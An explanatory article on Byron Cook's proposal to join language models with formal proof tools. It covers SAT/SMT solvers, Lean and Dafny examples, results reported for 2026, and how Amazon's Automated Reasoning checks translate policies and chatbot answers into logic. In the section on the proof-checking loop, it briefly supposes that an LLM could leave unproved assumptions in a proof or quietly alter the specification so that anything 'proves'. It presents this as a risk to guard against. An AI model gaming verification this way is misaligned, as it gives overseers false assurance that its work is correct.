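# Byron Cook on language models that write formal specifications and proofs

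## Who Byron Cook is and why he wants to join language models to proof tools

Byron Cook is a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, the use of algorithms to find or check proofs in mathematical logic. He founded the automated reasoning group at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In recent years he has argued for combining his field's tools with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and can now also write code, logic and proofs. In the arrangement he favors, the model drafts a formal statement of what should hold, or a proof of it, and a mechanical checker accepts or rejects the draft. Researchers use the term neurosymbolic AI for systems that combine neural networks with tools that manipulate logical formulas.

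### From device drivers to Amazon

When the podcast Software Engineering Daily interviewed Cook in April 2026, AWS employed him as a vice president and distinguished scientist. He also held a professorship at University College London and managed programs for DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department. He began working part-time at DARPA in October 2024, according to the agency's biography page, *Byron Cook*.

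He came to the subject as a student at Evergreen State College, through a year-long course with a logician around 1993 or 1994, as he recalls in an interview that accompanies Chaffee's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy* (2026). In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly, a flaw that cost the company about $475 million, and Intel hired logicians to prove parts of its designs correct. Cook, by then a doctoral student, interned there. Around 2000, Windows was crashing too often for data centers. By Cook's account, 85% of the crashes came from device drivers, the small programs that run hardware such as printers and disks. He contributed to SLAM, a Microsoft project that checked drivers automatically.

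Cook became known for work that began in a carpool. He rode with a developer of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, who kept using the word "eventually" to describe what the kernel should do when something happened. Cook realized that this was the question of termination, whether a program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing had shown that no tool can handle every program, always finish, and always answer this question correctly. Many computer scientists took that to mean that automatic termination proving was hopeless, but Cook took it to mean that a tool had to give up one of those requirements. His tool, Terminator, was useful even though it could sometimes fail to answer. He aimed it at drivers, which had few loops and fairly simple data structures, so that it would not fail often enough to annoy anyone.

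In *The Great Security Update*, a December 2025 podcast conversation from The Cognitive Revolution, Cook says he joined AWS in 2014. (Young (2026), in *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI*, a report of Cook's talk at Columbia University, gives 2015.) He listed the company's top twenty security worries, picked four or five that suited his tools, and hired a few friends. One result was IAM Access Analyzer, which lets customers check who their access rules let in. His group also proved correct the code that decides, more than a billion times a second, whether AWS should allow a request. Cook points out that "correct" here means only that the code follows the definition of the policy language that the group had written earlier. He told Booz Allen, the consulting firm that published Chaffee, that Amazon now has about 350 people with doctorates working in this area.

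### The basic terms, on one bank account

Cook's argument depends on a few technical terms, and one example can explain most of them. Suppose a bank has a routine for withdrawals, and a customer with balance *b* asks for an amount *a*. If *a* ≤ *b*, the new balance is *b* − *a*; otherwise nothing changes.

A formal specification is a statement, written in a logical language, of what must be true of a program, an agent or an answer. For this routine, the bank might require that a balance that starts at zero or above never drops below zero. If *b* is the starting balance and *b′* is the new balance, the specification is "if *b* ≥ 0, then *b′* ≥ 0".

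A proof is a finite argument in which every step follows an agreed rule. The proof here needs two cases. If *a* > *b*, the balance doesn't change, so *b′* = *b* ≥ 0. If *a* ≤ *b*, subtracting *a* from both sides gives 0 ≤ *b* − *a*, and *b* − *a* is the new balance. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, while a tester could try only some of them.

A proof checker is a program that reads such an argument and confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Cook compares the rules to those of chess because there are few of them and they allow no exceptions. If someone tried to derive 0 ≤ *b* − *a* from the weaker premise *a* ≤ *b* + 1, the checker would reject the line. It applies the same rules whether a professor or an LLM wrote the argument.

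SAT and SMT solvers search automatically. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. Given "*p* or *q*, and not *p*", it returns *p* false and *q* true. An SMT solver also handles numbers and other data types. To check the bank's routine, an engineer has the solver look for values that would make it fail, with *b* ≥ 0, *a* ≤ *b* and *b* − *a* < 0. None exist, and when the solver reports this, the engineer has the same guarantee as before without having written a proof. If the programmer had typed *a* ≤ *b* + 1 by mistake, the solver could return *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, which would overdraw the account by one dollar.

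That kind of search can't settle some statements. For those, people use interactive theorem provers such as Lean, in which a person or an LLM writes the proof and a small trusted program checks each step. To prove that the whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*, someone has to think of using induction, which means showing that the formula holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Lean then checks both parts. Cook says "automated reasoning" is almost a misnomer for this kind of work, since only the checking is automatic.

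Autoformalization is the automatic translation of natural language into a formal language, now usually by an LLM. For example, it might turn "an account must never go below zero" into the formula above. Cook calls the result a "logical twin" of the sentence.

A formal specification can fail to capture what people intend. Nothing in the bank's specification rules out a withdrawal of minus 100 dollars, which would add 100 dollars to the account. The routine allows it, and the proof still goes through because the formula the solver checks doesn't exclude negative amounts. Cook says getting the specification right is by far the hardest part of the job.

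### What each side lacks

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that SAT solvers passed human ability long ago but were "extremely brittle to use". An engineer can give one the design of a railway switching system, with millions of variables, and it will find a bad configuration or show that there is none. He said all of humanity working together could not do that in the same time. But to use a solver, the engineer had to write the question in logic, decide what to assume about the compiler and the processor, and phrase it all so that the search would finish.

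Cook's offhand estimate is that maybe 3,000 people worldwide specialize in the field, and his account of Amazon's early days fits that. He brought in four or five friends from earlier jobs, who sat at terminals and steered the provers by hand. They had read the old proofs and could guess which approach would work. Cook says they were the "neuro" in a neurosymbolic system, years before LLMs were available to fill that role.

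Cook describes the weakness of language models most fully in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025), an essay he wrote for Fortune that September. He calls hallucination, the production of false statements, fundamental to how language models work and even their greatest asset, because it is how they find links between distant concepts. It becomes a serious problem where truth matters, as in answering a question about a health care policy or writing code that has to call another company's software correctly. The risk is greater still with agents, LLM-based systems that act on their own, because they can take irreversible actions such as sending money that nobody can get back.

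This stretches the word, because finding an unexpected connection is different from stating a falsehood, and a developer could reduce the falsehoods without losing the connections. But the argument requires only that LLMs are inventive, that they are sometimes wrong, and that a fluent answer looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

Language models and proof tools may each have what the other lacks. An LLM can do the writing that used to require a rare expert, and its mistakes do little harm when a checker rejects every bad proof. Cook told Werner Vogels in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, published in February 2026, that the two approaches complement each other "if done right". Kathleen Fisher, who ran cybersecurity research at the think tank RAND, appeared with Cook on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said formal methods give guarantees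 but are inflexible and hard to use, while AI is flexible and easy to use but often untrustworthy.

I would be a mistake to read the exchange as even.

A proof checker rejects an LLM's faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model, but no comparable tool rejects a faulty specification, as with the negative withdrawal. Joining LLMs to proof tools therefore addresses errors in proofs much more completely than errors in the translation that comes before them. Cook conceded this when he spoke to Werner Vogels, naming getting autoformalization right first among the biggest challenges, followed by the difficulty groups of people have in agreeing on rules at all.

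He is less careful elsewhere. In the same conversation he called neurosymbolic AI "the only way" to deliver the trust that customers want, but he didn't argue against any alternative. He told Booz Allen that the combination gives 100% assurance of what is true and untrue, yet on The Cognitive Revolution he said that assurance can rise but never reach 100%, since every proof assumes something about the processor, the operating system and ultimately physics. The two remarks are consistent only if the first means certainty given those assumptions, which is still much more than testing offers.

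Cook says in Fortune that the tools are typically cheap to run, with steps that take milliseconds on an ordinary computer and don't need the power-hungry chips behind LLMs. He adds that a tool that cannot settle a question returns "I don't know" instead of making something up. Both points hold for many problems, but he also told The Cognitive Revolution that renaming a variable can turn a three-second proof into one that takes 400 seconds or never finishes. A tool that never finishes is less helpful to an engineer with a deadline than one that returns "I don't know".

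### Three places to join them

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that the advantages of combining logic with an LLM depend on the stage at which the logic is introduced. One stage is training, when a developer can use Lean to generate large numbers of true and false theorems, knowing for certain which are which, and train a model on them. Cook gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and says that the benefit extends to tasks as far from mathematics as designing recipes. This training makes a model reason better on average, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

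Checking the model's output does offer a guarantee, one answer at a time. Either the LLM writes its answer in a formal language or a separate step translates it, and a proof tool then checks the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal level in 2024, writes its proofs in Lean from the start, which makes them easier to check. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's written rules, must first translate those answers from English, so the guarantee applies only to the translated version.

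The remaining place is inside inference, when a trained model produces its text. In principle, the logic could steer an answer while the model is still generating it. Cook mentions this middle ground only briefly and says he sees much less of it than of the two extremes. A looser combination is already common, in which an LLM calls a solver partway through a task and continues with the result.

### Where the method applies

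Cook limits this approach to questions that have right and wrong answers. His standard example is eligibility under the Family and Medical Leave Act, the US law on unpaid leave from work. Others are tax rules, building codes and the correct use of a software library. In Fortune, he says he would doubt any set of axioms for what makes a song or poem good, and would question a tool that claimed to prove a home furnace will never break.

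The furnace and the poem are unsuited to formal proof for different reasons. Whether a furnace breaks is a factual matter, but it depends on metal and wear that no set of axioms fully captures. A poem has no agreed standard to write down. Cook also told Werner Vogels that he leaves poetry out because nobody needs to trust a poem the way they need to trust a bank. He admits that the boundary is blurry, since an argument in ordinary prose may rest on chemistry, which he regards as a formal system. A tool might then support the conclusion with some confidence short of proof.

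Even leave rules and building codes can be untidy. Cook notes that city codes pile up over the years and often conflict, so somebody has to settle what the rule is before a question about it has a right answer.

These domains also have the customers. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that the market for correct answers about law and tax in agent-run financial systems is so big that it is worth pursuing whatever happens with poems. He is an executive of a company that sells the tools. At Columbia he said that the security proofs had "added many zeros to the checks" that companies pay AWS, as Young reports. *The Hallucination Slayer*, a profile by Pavlus (2025) that the software vendor Kognitos reposted, quotes Cook's boss, Swami Sivasubramanian, on the hope that AI agents will become Amazon's next multibillion-dollar business, with automated reasoning as a key to their adoption. Lorica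 (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, notes that Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, is also an AWS vice president. On November 30, 2026, Amazon opened another product of this kind, Project C2, to selected customers. It combines LLMs with automated reasoning to hunt for rare bugs, and had found more than 800 of them in 22 open-source projects, according to Brooker (2026) in *Project C2*.

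None of this makes Cook wrong, and anyone can test part of what he says. Lean is free to download, so a skeptic can rerun a published Lean proof. But outsiders can't check his estimate that LLMs have made Amazon's proof experts a thousand times more productive, because only Amazon has the records.

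## How a language model finds a proof and a checker tests it

In the loop that Cook recommends, an LLM reads a specification and drafts a program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. A checker then accepts the proof or returns an error message, often with the line where the proof failed. The LLM uses that message to draft another version, and the loop repeats until the checker accepts one or the budget runs out. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype that GitHub's research group built with Microsoft Research. In the prototype, a team signs off on what the software should do, an agent writes the code, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. Tests cover whatever the team can't prove.

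Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucinated proofs don't matter, because the checker rejects them. This holds as long as the checker is correct and the LLM can't get around it. Dafny and Lean both let a user assume a statement without proving it, which is useful partway through a long proof. But an LLM that could leave such an assumption in its final draft, or change the specification unnoticed, could "prove" anything. Whoever runs the loop has to lock the specification and reject drafts with unproved assumptions.

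A rejection is also less informative than an acceptance. It means that one particular argument failed, and the program may still be correct.

### A small loop in Dafny

In Dafny, a programmer writes the specification next to the code, and the verifier turns both into queries for an SMT solver. The solver often can't complete the proof without help. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users must then supply extra annotations, and most developers never learned the logic needed to write them. The post describes dafny-annotator, a tool that has an LLM propose the annotations instead.

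Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, for any *n* ≥ 0, and to prove that the result is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. An LLM's first draft might be this:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The program is correct. For example, when *n* = 4, *s* goes through 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and 4 × 5/2 is 10. But the verifier can't run the loop for every *n*, so it needs an inductive invariant, a statement that holds when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. The LLM has proposed *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2.

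At the start *i* and *s* are both 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before some pass. The pass raises *i* by 1 and adds the new value to *s*, which makes *s* equal to *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1), where *i* is the old value. That simplifies to (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, which is the invariant with *i* + 1 in place of *i*.

The draft fails when the loop exits. At that point *i* < *n* is false, so the verifier can use only *i* ≥ *n* and *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2. Both are true if *n* = 3, *i* = 5 and *s* = 15, but the specification requires *s* = 6. The real program never reaches that state, because *i* goes up by one at a time and stops at *n*. The invariant doesn't rule it out, though, so the verifier reports that it could not prove the `ensures` line.

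With that message, the LLM can add a second line, `invariant i <= n`. This holds at the start because *n* ≥ 0. Each pass preserves it because a pass begins only when *i* < *n*, which for whole numbers means *i* + 1 ≤ *n*. When the loop ends, *i* ≥ *n* and *i* ≤ *n*, so *i* = *n*, and *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 follows.

Dafny also requires a proof that the loop ends. The loop must end because *n* − *i* is a whole number that never goes below zero and drops by 1 on every pass. Computer scientists call such a quantity a ranking function. Dafny can guess this one without help, and in harder cases the LLM can write one in a `decreases` line.

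If the LLM had proposed *s* = *i*² instead, the statement would have held at the start and after one pass, but not after two, when *s* is 3 and *i*² is 4. The verifier would have rejected it, and the only loss would have been a few seconds of computing.

### How Lean divides the work

In the Dafny example, the LLM wrote two lines and the solver did the algebra. In Lean, the LLM has to write the whole argument, which for this formula means both parts of the induction on *n*. It can use tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps such as the algebra, but Lean's core checker still checks every step they produce.

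Lean requires more writing than Dafny, but its users have to trust less software. A Dafny user relies on the translation from code to logic and on an SMT solver, both large programs. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small amount of code that is itself verified, a description that fits Lean much better than Dafny.

People also use Lean for software. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that an engineer who wants to start now should use Lean with a language model. For programs in other languages, such as Rust, he points to Strata, an open-source Amazon tool that translates them into a form Lean can handle.

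### Cook's ladder of difficulty

On The Cognitive Revolution, Cook ranked programs by how hard they are to reason about. The easiest have branches but no loops. His example is a line that launches rockets if some condition holds, and the question is whether any input can make it hold. This problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed input quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. SAT solvers are still very good at it, and they have improved from one annual competition to the next. Cook is especially impressed by Mallob, which runs many solvers across a network and passes partial results between them. He says Amazon's tools answer customers' questions about access rules and networks in under 20 seconds because they stick to problems of this kind.

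Proving that a program with loops never reaches a bad state requires finding an inductive invariant. This is sometimes easy. Amazon's proof about s2n, its open-source code for encrypted connections, runs without human help because loops in cryptographic code tend to be simple.

Termination is harder to prove, because any claim that something *eventually* happens needs a ranking function, and usually an invariant to show that the ranking function is valid. The hardest case is concurrency, where several threads of a program run at once and can interfere with each other. Cook uses rely-guarantee reasoning for this, which means writing down what each thread may assume about the others so that the prover can deal with one thread at a time.

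Before LLMs, tools could go beyond questions without loops only in certain domains, and human experts did the rest. Cook now asks an LLM for the invariant, the ranking function or the assumptions about other threads. With these supplied, the remaining questions have no loops, so solvers can handle them. The Dafny example worked this way, since each check concerned a single moment or a single pass. Cook doesn't expect LLMs to replace the solvers on these loop-free questions: "No LLM will ever beat them." He says the LLM does better at its own part when it can also read the documentation, the threat model and older proofs.

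Cook mentions that the bottom rung comes with restrictions on what the program may contain, and these limit the reduction. When a formula multiplies unknown whole numbers together, as *i*(*i* + 1) does, no algorithm can settle every case, even without loops. Solvers handle this example easily, but they may stall on a slightly more complicated one, and then the LLM has to break the step into smaller pieces.

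### The thousandfold claim and the results of 2026

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that he estimated Amazon's proof experts had become a thousand times more productive because they now let agents search for proofs, with thousands of jobs running at once. He gave no measurement to support the estimate. It may be based on the number of jobs, but running a thousand jobs doesn't necessarily produce a thousand useful theorems. Testing the claim would require counting the proofs each expert finishes on similar code, with and without an LLM.

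Still, the change has been large. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported the surprising result that the agent could complete many complex proof steps, although it needed a human "project manager" to guide it.

In September 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. A community effort to write a Lean version, led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, had been under way since 2024. Claude took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

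Anthropic describes that work as largely autonomous, but Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a researcher directed the agents and that they depended on Prove2Me, a platform that tracked which statements still needed proofs. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

Martin then describes a second run, which he calls a toy experiment, without the platform or the researcher. A team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, finished in 28.7 hours. They generated a third as much text as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved. They also had a newer model and far more agents, so comparing the two times reveals little about how much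 any one of these changes helped.

Fermat's Last Theorem suits the method unusually well because its statement fits on one line and any mathematician can confirm that the Lean version matches it. Software rarely comes with a specification that is so short and easy to check.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem got around this by taking their specifications from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude proved that such tests could never crash in 123 libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such work used to take years of expert effort.

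According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee is limited to 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, though a library could still return wrong answers.

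The work also exposed bugs, since a proof can't go through where the program is wrong. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude restate some of Anthropic's own code in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that those bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't show the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions.

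Amazon now also derives specifications from tests. Its open-source tool turns existing test suites into formal verification tasks, and Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) reports that these tasks catch buggy solutions the tests alone would miss.

All of this supports Cook's belief that LLMs have made proofs far easier to produce, but not the figure of 1,000, because a famous theorem and a set of crash tests are different from the work his colleagues were doing before.

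### What the search cannot settle

In Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, Cook illustrates the size of the search. Suppose a set of rules and a statement about them together take up 500 bits, about as much as a 63-character text message. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to set those bits, a number with 151 digits. All the computers in the world could not have tried every one since the beginning of time.

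SAT solvers avoid trying every combination of bits one by one. If a solver finds that two particular settings contradict each other whatever the other 498 bits are, it can discard a quarter of the combinations at once. Cook says this works remarkably fast in many cases, but not all.

Other problems can't be written as SAT problems. Cook imagines a tax rule that sets withholding at 30% if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and at 40% otherwise. The condition is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still unresolved when Cook wrote. A tool could prove that the rate is either 30% or 40% without being able to determine which.

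Goldbach's conjecture is a single hard question that somebody may answer, but no LLM can get around Turing's proof that termination is undecidable. An LLM joined to a checker is still an algorithm, so for some programs it will keep producing drafts forever. If an engineer stops it after a week without a proof, they still won't know whether one exists.

Cook also invents a rule that allows access if and only if the checking tool reports that access is not allowed. Either answer would be wrong, so Amazon's tool returns "Unknown". He connects this to Kurt Gödel's 1931 result, which implies that such a tool can't be both consistent and complete. Amazon chose consistency, so its tool leaves some questions unanswered.

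### Changing code and hidden assumptions

Cook says academics can celebrate once a proof goes through, but cloud software changes all the time and somebody has to keep repairing the proof. Even a harmless change can break one. If a programmer rewrites the summing loop to count down from *n* to 0, the result is the same, but the old invariant is now false. The new invariant is that *s* equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2 minus *i*(*i* + 1)/2, where the second term is the sum of the numbers not yet added.

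LLMs are well suited to repairing a proof after a program changes, because the specification stays the same and the checker can test the repair. Kathleen Fisher told The Cognitive Revolution that some tools already update proofs automatically when a change doesn't affect the main argument. Cook adds that proving two versions of a program equivalent is among the easier tasks in the field, because the old version serves as the specification for the new one.

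Anyone repairing a machine-written proof has a lot of text to deal with. Fisher says the human-written proof of seL4, a small operating system core, has about 100,000 lines for 10,000 lines of C. OpenNET reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody has to read the proofs for the guarantee to hold, but if the code changes and the LLM can't fix the proof, a person would struggle to take over.

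A proof also rests on assumptions about the compiler, the processor and the software that runs the program. The proof of the summing loop also assumes that whole numbers have no maximum, which is true in Dafny. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If a programmer copied the loop into such a program, the sum would exceed that maximum at *n* = 65,536, and the proof would no longer apply.

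Such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves exactly as the original program does. Fisher recalls that the first version made incorrect assumptions about its parser, the part that reads the program text, and its developers had to fix them later.

Engineers can avoid relying on a bug-free compiler by proving properties of the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Such a proof still depends on the model of the processor, and a proof about a RISC-V version of a library does not carry over to the x86 version that most people run.

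Software from other companies is harder to specify because the engineer may not be able to see the code. Cook starts by assuming that an outside service could return anything. If such a service supplied *n* to the summing routine, the verifier would reject the call, since *n* might be −2, for which the loop returns 0 and the formula gives 1. The engineer could then add a check for negative numbers, or assume that the service never sends one and hope that its owner doesn't change that behavior.

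## How Amazon's system turns written rules and answers into logic

Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon released on August 6, 2025, translates a company's policy document and its chatbot's answers from English into logic so that an SMT solver can compare them. A company can use it to check what its chatbot tells people about refunds or parental leave. Program code doesn't need this translation because it has an exact meaning, so a proof tool can work on it directly.

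*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the product works. Cook is one of the 30 co-authors. The Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) accepted the paper as an industrial report, according to CAV's *Accepted Papers*, and scheduled the talk for July 28, 2026. An earlier version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, appeared in November 2025.

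The system translates a policy into logic once, and people can correct the translation before the chatbot goes live. It then translates each answer as it arrives. Many earlier systems translated the rules and the question together every time, so nobody had a chance to review the translated rules.

### From a document to a policy model

The paper's running example is a park with complicated prices. Regular admission is $50, and low-season admission is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a flat $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of their final admission with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for a block of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% federal tax applies to "the final expense".

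From this text the system builds a policy model, a list of variables and a list of rules that relate them. Each variable has a type and a description in English. For example, `isLowSeason` is true or false, and `feeAfterDiscount` is a number that stands for the fee after discounts but before tax. The low-season rule looks like this in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to:

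```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

Under one rule, if it is low season, then the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. Another rule limits the number of credits to half of `feeAfterDiscount`, which the system wrote by requiring twice the number of credits to be no more than `feeAfterDiscount`.

LLMs reason less reliably over long documents full of irrelevant detail, so the software first splits the policy into passages. For each passage, an LLM picks out the statements that it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for them. It has access to its earlier declarations for that passage, which helps it avoid duplicates. If it writes a malformed line, the software returns the line with the reason for the failure, and the LLM tries again. This loop catches only bad syntax, so a rule with 0.57 in place of 0.75 would pass.

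Because the LLM handles the passages separately, it may call the same thing `isSenior` in one and `visitorOver65` in another. The software therefore turns each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It groups the variables whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction and merges each group. Where two variables share a name but belong to different groups, it renames them. Then it updates the rules to match and drops exact duplicates.

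Mistakes at this step could be serious. A visitor described by one name for seniors would not get a discount attached to the other if the software failed to merge the two names. If it merged the date of booking with the date of travel, a refund rule could give the wrong result for almost everyone.

The rules can use whole numbers, real numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options, but not quantifiers, the logical equivalents of "for every" and "there is some". An and colleagues reason that companies write policies for people to read, so the policies rarely need complex quantification. But a quantifier would have helped in the park example.

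### How people correct the rules

An and colleagues ran this stage on a 274-page document with about 500 tokens per page (a token is a word or part of a word). The stage produced 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Reading every rule carefully gives strong assurance, but few people will manage that for 1,467 interacting rules, so the product offers several other ways to find errors.

An automatic check lists unused variables, rules that contradict one another, and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. An isolated group may mean that a merge failed.

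For people who can't read SMT-LIB, the software displays the rules in structured English, such as "if it is low season, then ...". It writes this text from fixed templates because an LLM might describe a rule that isn't there. A reviewer who spots a mistake can explain it in ordinary English, and an LLM then edits the policy model.

Since February 2026 the product has also linked policies to the source text, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that breaks the document into numbered statements and lists the ones that support each rule. The report also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it.

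A customer can also write tests, each with a question, an answer and the expected verdict. If the system returns a different verdict, either the rules are wrong or the system mistranslated the test. Tests generated by the solver avoid this uncertainty because they are already in logical form. The solver looks for a combination of values that the rules allow, and a person decides whether the policy should allow it. If the solver produced an example in which a visitor used 40 credits toward a $38 fee, anyone who knew the park's policy would object, and the fault could only be in the rules. In June 2026 Amazon added workflows that automate some of the repairs, including one for customers who have already written tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

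Some errors in a policy model look harmless. AWS warns, for example, about rules with no "if" part. The bare line `eligibleForParentalLeave` makes everyone eligible, so a question from someone who isn't eligible will contradict the policy. Making "veteran" and "teacher" options of a single customer-type variable is also a mistake, because a variable can have only one value at a time and some customers are both.

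### Translating an answer several times

When the chatbot answers a question, LLMs translate the exchange into pairs, each with premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. The premises are the facts of the case, which often come from the question. The conclusion is what the chatbot tells the user. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise `totalAdmissionFund` ≥ 50 and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`.

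The LLMs have to use the policy model's variables, and AWS calls the descriptions of those variables the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", an LLM may not translate "2 years" correctly. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months, so that 2 years becomes 24.

An LLM can misread a sentence even with good descriptions, so the system uses redundant translation, in which several LLMs (three in the paper's main setup) translate the same text independently. AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* adds that the LLMs run at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. A solver then compares the translations.

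The comparison relies on entailment. A translation *T* entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation where *T* is true, which logicians write as *T* ⊨ followed by the statement. The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies". With *k* translations, the confidence in a pair is

confidence(*P*, *C*) = (number of translations *T* such that *T* ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*) and *T* ⊭ ¬*P*) / *k*

Suppose someone asks whether a senior with $35.40 can visit in low season, and the chatbot answers no. If all three LLMs produce those premises and the conclusion "entry is not allowed", the confidence is 3/3. If one of them omits the "no" and produces "entry is allowed" instead, the system has two premise-conclusion pairs, with confidence 2/3 and 1/3. By default it requires 3/3, so neither pair passes.

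The second condition, *T* ⊭ ¬*P*, excludes contradictory translations. Suppose an LLM returns both "*P* implies entry" and "*P* implies no entry". Both can be true only if *P* is false, so together they entail ¬*P*. But if *P* is false, "*P* implies *C*" is true for any *C*, so without this condition the translation would count as support for every conclusion.

Since the solver compares meaning, the LLMs don't have to write identical formulas. "At least 50" and "not less than 50" support each other fully. Support can also go in only one direction. A translation in which anyone with at least $40 can enter supports one in which anyone with at least $50 can enter, but the second doesn't support the first because it doesn't cover people with $45.

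An earlier research system, LINC, also translated a text several times, but it ran the solver on each translation and took a majority vote of the verdicts. Two translations can get the same verdict but differ in meaning, and the vote would miss that difference. Neither method catches a mistake that all the LLMs make, because their agreement then results in a confidence of 1.

In Amazon Science, Cook gives the example of a benefit for employees with contracts of at least 0.2 full-time equivalent, or a fifth of a full-time job. An employee tells the chatbot that they spend 20% of their time at work, except when they took time off last year to help a relative recover from surgery. One LLM might translate this as a contract of exactly 0.2, which qualifies. Another might treat the time off as lowering the figure and write "less than 0.2", which doesn't qualify. The solver can show that the translations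 differ, because 0.2 satisfies the first formula but not the second.

The system then returns both translations and the value that separates them, and the chatbot can ask the employee to confirm that their contract is for at least 20% of full time. Cook compares this to an interviewer who asks for the same information in different ways to check that the story stays consistent. If the employee confirms it, the premise is established, and nobody has to guess what they meant about the time off.

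### The verdicts

Once the translations agree, the solver compares the pair with the policy model *M*. The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | The conclusion must be false |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | The conclusion must be true |
| Satisfiable | Neither *C* nor ¬*C* follows from *M* ∧ *P* | The conclusion could be true or false |

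The solver checks whether an answer is Valid by looking for a counterexample, as with the bank's withdrawals. It has to rule out Impossible first, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion and its opposite. If the rules can't all be true together, every answer comes out Impossible.

Three other results mean the system never compared the answer with the policy. TranslationAmbiguous means the LLMs disagreed too much. NoTranslations means the text, or part of it, doesn't fit the policy's variables, as when someone asks an HR chatbot about the weather. TooComplex means the text or its translation was too long to process.

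AWS illustrates Valid with a rule that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. In the example, the chatbot correctly tells a full-time employee with 18 months of service that they are eligible. If the employee had worked for only 3 months, the same answer would be Satisfiable under that rule alone, even though most people would call it wrong. The rule covers only employees with more than 12 months of service and leaves open whether newer employees qualify some other way.

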